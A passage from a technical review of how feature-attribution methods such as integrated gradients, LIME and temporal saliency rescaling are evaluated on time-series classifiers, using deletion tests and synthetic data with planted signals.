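IG clearly beat the random order on all three networks. This is better evidence than a test with zeros, because noise does not match IG's baseline so closely. Shapley sampling was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations of network and data set. KernelSHAP, one of the most successful methods in Schlegel and Keim's tests, did about as well as chance. The study did not include LIME, LRP or the plain gradient.

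Turbé and colleagues also compared the relevance scores with the changes in output. A point with 10% of the total relevance did not reliably account for 10% of the prediction, so the scores worked better as a ranking than as shares of the prediction.

Šimić and colleagues note that this correction needs a specially trained network, so it cannot test explanations of a model already in use, and that it relies on a single replacement. The match with the training data is also only approximate, because training scatters noise at random, while the deletion test may concentrate it on, say, the peak of every heartbeat.

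In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) replaced each top-ranked point in an electrocardiogram with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus slight noise. An ordinary network can handle this replacement more easily. They altered 30% of the input in 30 steps and measured performance by AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. All their models started above 0.95.

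Saliency and gradient times input lowered the AUROC to about 0.65, while most of the 12 methods lowered it only to about 0.75. Saliency was therefore among the best methods here, although it did no better than a random order in most of the EEG tests that replaced points with zeros. The different replacement values probably explain part of this reversal, since the change in a linear model's output now depends on how far a reading is from its neighbours rather than from zero. But they can't explain all of it, because gradient times input did well in both studies, and the data and networks also differed.

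### When opposite effects cancel

Even with a perfect replacement value, deleting many points at once can hide their importance. Suppose a model gives a patient a 62% probability of dying in hospital. It starts from 50% and adds the effects of four readings. When the test deletes a reading, that reading's effect disappears.

| Reading | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the probability | +0.30 | −0.28 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

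A correct ranking by absolute effect puts A and B first, but deleting both lowers the probability by only 0.02, from 0.62 to 0.60, because their opposite effects nearly cancel. Deleting C and D, which a poor ranking puts first, changes it by 0.10, so the poor ranking scores better on the test. Jang and colleagues raise this objection in the paper that introduced TIMING, their variant of IG that keeps random segments at their real values. They argue that the usual tests reward methods whose top-ranked points all push the prediction in the same direction.

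Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes one point at a time and adds up the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x^{(k)}) - F(x^{(k+1)}) \big\|_1$$

$x^{(k)}$ is the window after the test deletes the $k$ points with the largest absolute scores, and $F$ is the vector of class probabilities. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, so with two classes each change counts twice. For the patient, the correct ranking now scores $2 \times (0.30 + 0.28) = 1.16$ and the poor one $2 \times (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.20$. A smaller sum is better in a companion measure that deletes the lowest-ranked points first.

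Jang and colleagues showed the problem on a GRU, a simpler variant of the LSTM, that used 48 hours of hospital records with 32 variables to predict deaths. Extrmask, in the table, learns which points to mask and what to replace them with.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after deleting 10% at once | CPD, first 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| IG, absolute scores | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| IG, signed scores | 85.5% | 0.248 |
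| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Lower is better in the first column. Ranking the same IG scores with their signs moves IG from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it, because the effects of the deleted points no longer cancel each other out. The absolute ranking is better on CPD. If a paper compares a signed ranking from one method with an absolute ranking from another, the difference it reports may therefore come almost entirely from this choice.

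LIME scored only 0.071 on the same network. Jang and colleagues describe no segments for LIME, so it probably had to score all 1,536 points separately. The test that produced these scores replaced the removed points with zero, which is also IG's baseline. When the test replaced them with averages instead, IG's score fell by half, to 0.172. TIMING's lead over IG shrank from 0.024 to 0.005, less than either method's standard error of 0.011. On simulated data from faulty boilers, TIMING stayed far ahead with both replacements.

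The size of a CPD score also depends on the model. On the same hospital task, IG scored 0.925 on a convolutional network and 0.103 on a transformer. The convolutional network's probabilities may move more when readings are removed, so the gap does not show that IG explains that network nine times as well.

Adding up every movement also means that alternating between positive and negative points can inflate the measure. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask users not to arrange the order by sign. Suppose four equally important points contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to a total, and a logistic function turns the total into a probability. The total is 0, so the probability is 0.5. Deleting the two positive points first lowers the probability to 0.12 and then 0.02, where the curve is nearly flat, and the CPD for all four deletions is 1.93. Alternating the signs keeps the probability moving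 between 0.5 and 0.12 and gives a CPD of 3.05.

The measure also counts changes in the model's output caused by off-distribution series, so many rankings will score high if the output is erratic on damaged series. Removing points in random order would show how much of the score comes from this effect, but the paper's tables do not include that test.

LIME's results are very different on Switch-Feature, a synthetic task from the same paper. Each series has 100 time steps and three channels, and a hidden state determines which channel matters at each step. Because the relevant points are known, Jang and colleagues could measure precision, the share of highlighted points that are relevant. LIME's precision was 0.949 and IG's was 0.918, while their CPD scores were almost equal, at 0.195 and 0.196.

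The 0.031 gap in precision could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.015 for LIME and 0.019 for IG. Still, LIME clearly didn't fail here as it seemed to on the hospital records, probably in part because it had only 300 points to score instead of 1,536. The methods with the highest precision, Extrmask and ContraLSP, had lower CPD scores than either LIME or IG. Jang and colleagues give more weight to CPD because a model doesn't have to use the points that generated the data.

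### Average results and single windows

Studies of forecasting models from 2026 show that IG can do well on one data set and poorly on another. *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the top-ranked past readings with the channel's mean and reported the percentage of forecast horizons that passed its test:

| Data set | IG | TimeSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 83.8 | 99.1 | 13.9 |
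| Exchange rates | 83.8 | 67.6 | 17.3 |
| Influenza-like illness | 76.1 | 44.4 | 17.0 |
| Weather | 48.5 | 64.8 | 7.4 |

IG beat the random order by a wide margin on all four data sets, but it beat TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, on only two.

Results also vary between series in the same data set. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) drew 30 series at random from a collection of 174,685 and compared its rankings with random orders. The rankings were clearly better on average in both deletion and insertion, but in the deletion test the standard deviation of the advantage was about as large as its mean. If the advantage were normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than a random order for roughly one series in six. The result may also depend on the class of the series, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*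 discusses.

A good average therefore does not show that the explanation of a particular window is correct. Cui and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that classified the same EEG recording and whose maps looked similar. For one network, deleting the highlighted 7% of the data lowered the probability of the predicted class from 0.5 to 0. For the other, deleting the top-ranked channel raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98. They recommend running the test on each recording and printing the result beneath its map, so readers can reject an explanation like the second one.

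## Planted signals as a test

The verdict of a deletion test can change with the replacement value. Researchers who generate their own series know in advance which points carry the information about the class, and they can compare a ranking with those points directly. Such a test has four steps:

1. Generate background series, such as noise, that look the same for every class.
2. Add a pattern that depends on the class at known points, and record these points in a mask.
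3. Train a model and check that it classifies new series accurately.
4. Rank the points of each new series and compare the ranking with the mask.

### Generating and scoring the series

Until recently, most research groups wrote their own generator for this. Baer (2026) offers a shared Python package, *xaitimesynth*, instead. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a random walk, and a pattern, such as a peak or a trough, for each class and channel. The package adds the two together and stores the mask. Users compute attributions separately, so they can score any method on any network with the same data. They can also test for specific weaknesses, such as whether a method misses patterns that appear in only one channel.

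*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used the package in a study with human participants. Each series was a random walk of 200 steps with a peak or valley spanning 15% of its length. The study moved the highlighted region away from the true one to produce explanations with a known amount of error.

The package includes eight measures, which can give very different results for the same ranking. Suppose the signal is planted in a window of 30 steps out of 100. A method gives one planted step 90% of the total relevance and spreads the other 10% evenly over the 70 steps outside the window. Its relevance mass accuracy, the share of relevance inside the window, is 0.9. It also passes the pointing game, which only checks whether the top-ranked step is planted. But its relevance rank accuracy is about 0.03, because only one of its top 30 steps is planted.

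Many studies score rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall, the share of planted points that the method highlights, as the threshold for highlighting falls. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random one has an area roughly equal to the share of all points that are planted.

### What an accurate model can leave out

All these measures treat the mask as the correct answer. The usual justification, as Baer describes it, is that an accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else separates the classes. But the model may rely on only part of that pattern.

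Each series in Ismail and colleagues' 2020 benchmark has 50 time steps and 50 channels. The benchmark adds 1 to the planted points in one class and subtracts 1 from them in the other. If the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, averaging three planted points identifies the class 96% of the time, and averaging nine does so 99.9% of the time. Some of the data sets have more than 875 planted points. A trained network probably uses many of them, but we can't tell how many from its accuracy.

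Even a perfect classifier may not need every planted point. In FreqSum, a data set that Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues used in *TimeSliver* (2026), each series contains two planted waves with frequencies between 10 and 50. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. If one wave has a frequency of 10, the sum can't exceed 60, so the classifier doesn't need the other wave, but the mask still includes it.

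A model can also use a shortcut outside the planted points, which standardising each series separately can create. Suppose the background noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the pattern raises the readings by 2 for 30 of 150 steps in class 0 and for 60 steps in class 1. Before standardisation, the background averages zero in both classes. Afterwards it averages about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. A network could then classify the series from the background alone, and a faithful ranking would highlight points that the mask counts as noise.

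To reduce these problems, some studies place the pattern at random positions so that the model can't use position as a shortcut. Ismail and colleagues reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%, which excludes cases like the LSTM in their earlier study that had never learned the early signal. They also replaced the top-ranked points with fresh noise from the generator and measured how far accuracy fell. The noise keeps the altered series closer to the training data than zeros would, although no training series has gaps in its signal.

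The accuracy check is not very informative when the signal is redundant. If a model simply adds up 875 planted points, removing the top 800 in a perfect ranking would still leave the model right about 99.4% of the time.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines a feature's importance through interventions and constructs the correct explanation from that definition. It applies this method to images, time series and tabular data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) uses no planted ground truth and judges explanations by whether they identify the features that best predict the model's outputs.

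If shortcuts are unlikely, precision is safer evidence than recall. Highlighting pure noise is a mistake however many planted points the model uses, but leaving out a planted point can be correct if the model doesn't use it.

### Right time steps, wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues combined ten layouts of planted points with seven kinds of background to make 70 data sets. In some layouts the points form a box in the middle of the window, and in others the box moves from sample to sample. Large boxes fill more than 35% of the window and small ones less than 10%. The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with access to all earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. The ten attribution methods included the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion, but not LRP or LIME.

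No method was consistently best, and many results were close to those of a random ranking. On the LSTM, replacing the top-ranked points lowered accuracy about as much as replacing random ones, whichever method produced the ranking. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall.

The recall figures can overstate how many planted points a method found, because Ismail and colleagues weighted each point by its score. Suppose a method gives five planted points a score of 0.18 each and misses five others, which score 0.01 each. Ordinary recall is 0.5, but weighted recall is 0.95 because the missed points carry little weight.

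The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all the channels at those steps. For the engine, these scores would show when a fault began but not which sensor recorded it.

To find the cause, Ismail and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels. The maps were clear for a convolutional network given the digits as images and for a TCN given each digit as one channel with 784 steps. The maps became harder to interpret when the TCN received the same pixels as two channels or as 28. They concluded that the methods fail when an input has both a time axis and a channel axis, but left the exact mechanism an open question.

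Weight sharing may be part of the answer. A recurrent network reads the channels with the same weights at every step, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}} = \sum_k \delta_{t,k}\, w_{k,d}$$

where $w_{k,d}$ is the weight from channel $d$ to hidden unit $k$, and $\delta_{t,k}$ is the output's sensitivity to that unit's input at step $t$. With a single hidden unit, the absolute gradient would rank the channels in the same order at every step, whichever channel carried the signal at that moment. With more units the order can change, but only if different units matter at different steps. This could explain errors when the planted channels change over time, but not when they stay the same.

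### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the methods found time steps more reliably than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution for the original window.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. This gives the time relevance of that step. Repeat for every step.
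3. For each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel relevance.
4. Multiply the two values to get the final score of each point.

For a TCN, combining TSR with the gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. If the first pair of figures is for large boxes, even 0.399 is not far above chance, because planted points fill more than 35% of the window.

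TSR also takes more computation. For an engine window with 160 steps and 20 channels, it needs 480 extra attributions if a tenth of the steps exceed the threshold. A faster version masks each whole step and each whole channel once, which takes 180. TSR didn't improve SmoothGrad, probably because SmoothGrad's random noise changes the scores even when nothing is masked.

Because TSR measures importance by changes in the attribution, combining it with the gradient gives every point a score of zero on a linear model, whose gradient never changes. Combined with gradient times input, TSR favours points in time steps that contain other important points. Suppose a linear model has one point with a score of 2.5 at one step and two points with scores of 2 at another. TSR rescales the first score to 6.25 and the other two to 8 each, so the first point falls from first place to last, although the original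 scores were exact.

### Simulated brain recordings

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes and trained a convolutional network on three tasks. The classes differed in the timing and shape of a brain response in the first task, in its frequency in the second, and in the side of the brain it came from in the third. Each task had five noise levels, with signal-to-noise ratios from −3.5 to −23 decibels.

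They compared twelve methods, including saliency, input times gradient, LRP, DeepLIFT and several relatives of Grad-CAM, but not LIME or integrated gradients. One caption expands "IxG" as "integrated gradient", but the methods section defines it as input times gradient.

To test how well each method recovered the planted signal's timing and frequency, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured the share of relevance that fell on the signal. DeepLIFT had the highest share, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. LRP and gradient times input give nearly the same results in this ReLU network, so they are hardly independent evidence. Grad-CAM was best at locating the signal on the scalp but poor at timing, because it stretches a coarse map from a late layer to the length of the input.

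Saliency located the signal fairly well, but its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the labels or the network's weights. This result conflicts with the image study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the plain gradient passed both tests, and with the pen-movement results of Mercier and colleagues.

Part of the conflict might come from discarding the sign of the scores. If the architecture gives all networks smaller gradients at the edges of the window, two maps of absolute values can look alike even when the networks have learned different things. Signed scores, such as those of gradient times input, are less likely to look alike for this reason. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal instead emphasise saturation and inactive neurons, which could explain DeepLIFT's better accuracy but not directly why saliency maps stay similar.

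The noisiest recordings are weak evidence about any method because the network may not have properly learned the planted signal. In the frequency task, its accuracy fell from 98% at the lowest noise level to 42% at the highest, compared with 25% for guessing. In the timing task, the planted responses occur at about 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds, so the network could recognise an early response partly from the absence of a later one. A ranking that showed this would not match the mask and would count as wrong.

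### When planted signals and deletion tests disagree

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* applied both kinds of test to the same attributions. It used eight data sets, in which each series had 150 steps of noise and contained a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. Both classes in a data set had the same kind of pattern, but in one class it was either twice as strong or twice as long. The attributions came from the gradient, IG and occlusion, applied to two deep convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime.

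The planted-signal score was the AUPRC, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. The deletion score was the average gap in the predicted class's probability between deleting the lowest-ranked points first and deleting the highest-ranked points first. Higher values are better for both scores. These are the results for the ResNet on sine waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement value:

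| Method | Planted score, weak wave | Planted score, strong wave | Deletion score, weak wave | Deletion score, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| IG | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | near 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

All three methods explained strong waves better than weak ones when scored against the planted signal, but weak waves better when scored by deletion. The two tests also ranked the methods differently, with occlusion scoring best against the planted signal and IG scoring best by deletion for weak waves.

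Averaged over methods and networks, the planted score was higher for the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, while the deletion score was higher for the weaker or shorter pattern in six. For individual series, the two scores had Spearman correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

The ResNet's deletion scores are surprising because deleting part of a strong wave should make it look more like a weak one and lower the model's confidence. InceptionTime's scores were closer to what was expected, at 0.37 for weak waves and 0.45 for strong ones when the gradient ranked the points. Side effects of the zeros may have affected the ResNet's scores, so the disagreement depends partly on the network.

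The study proposes that models may rely on a few informative points instead of the whole planted window. For a raised level, the attributions probably concentrate on the jumps at its edges. A ranking with only these jumps at the top gets a low planted score, even though the edges are what a model needs to tell a long level from a short one.

The standardisation shortcut described earlier might also have affected the results. The data set with raised levels of different length uses the same numbers as that example. If the study standardised each series separately, as its wording suggests, the background in this data set contained information about the class. This is also the only data set where the planted score was lower for the longer pattern, at about chance level.

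An average over both classes can hide opposite results, so it makes sense to report each class separately. On real data, which usually has no mask, a good deletion score doesn't show that a ranking covers the whole pattern an engineer is looking for.

### IG and LIME in benchmarks from 2026

Pandey and colleagues scored IG and LIME on a convolutional network, using four data sets with planted signals. Besides FreqSum, they used two versions of SeqComb, where the class depends on two rising or falling stretches together, and LowVar, where it depends on an unusually steady stretch in one channel. The network's accuracy was 93% on FreqSum and 100% on the others. The table shows the AUPRC for time steps.

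| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one channel | SeqComb, four channels | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIMESegment | – | 0.76 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

LIME was barely better than chance on all four. LIMESegment, which masks segments and fills them with a background signal, did more than twice as well as IG on the only data set where Pandey and colleagues could apply it.

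The number of points can't fully explain LIME's failure, because single-channel SeqComb has only 200, and LIME did well on a synthetic task with 300 in the study by Jang and colleagues. The type of signal may matter more. Masking one step hardly affects whether a long stretch rises or falls, so if LIME scored every step separately, sampling error could easily have hidden such small effects.

IG's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on LowVar. They also depend on the network. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, measured an AUPRC of 0.576 for IG on single-channel SeqComb with a transformer, compared with 0.36 on the convolutional network. Averaged over thresholds, IG's precision was 0.816 and its recall 0.287. Most of the points it highlighted belonged to the planted pattern,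 but it missed much of that pattern. Leaving those points out may be correct if the transformer needed only part of the pattern.

With four channels, IG's AUPRC on the transformer was 0.330, and on LowVar it was 0.869. The two papers' figures for these data sets can't be compared directly because Zheng and colleagues scored every point, while Pandey and colleagues scored whole time steps.

A method that does well on planted data may not do well on real data. LIMESegment clearly beat IG on the planted signal, but it was only slightly better than a random order on the FordA machine recordings. For those recordings, Pandey and colleagues hid all but the top-ranked steps, retrained the models and measured the area under the accuracy curve. IG scored 93.7, LIMESegment 76.1 and the random order 73.9.

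Both papers introduce a method that outperforms IG on planted signals. Pandey and colleagues' method, TimeSliver, reached 0.94 to 0.99 on their four data sets. But TimeSliver is a network that explains its own predictions, so its explanations and IG's are of different models. Zheng and colleagues' method, TimeX++, had a higher AUPRC than IG on all four of their planted data sets, but Pandey and colleagues found that it tied with IG on FreqSum, at 0.59. Neither paper tested LRP.
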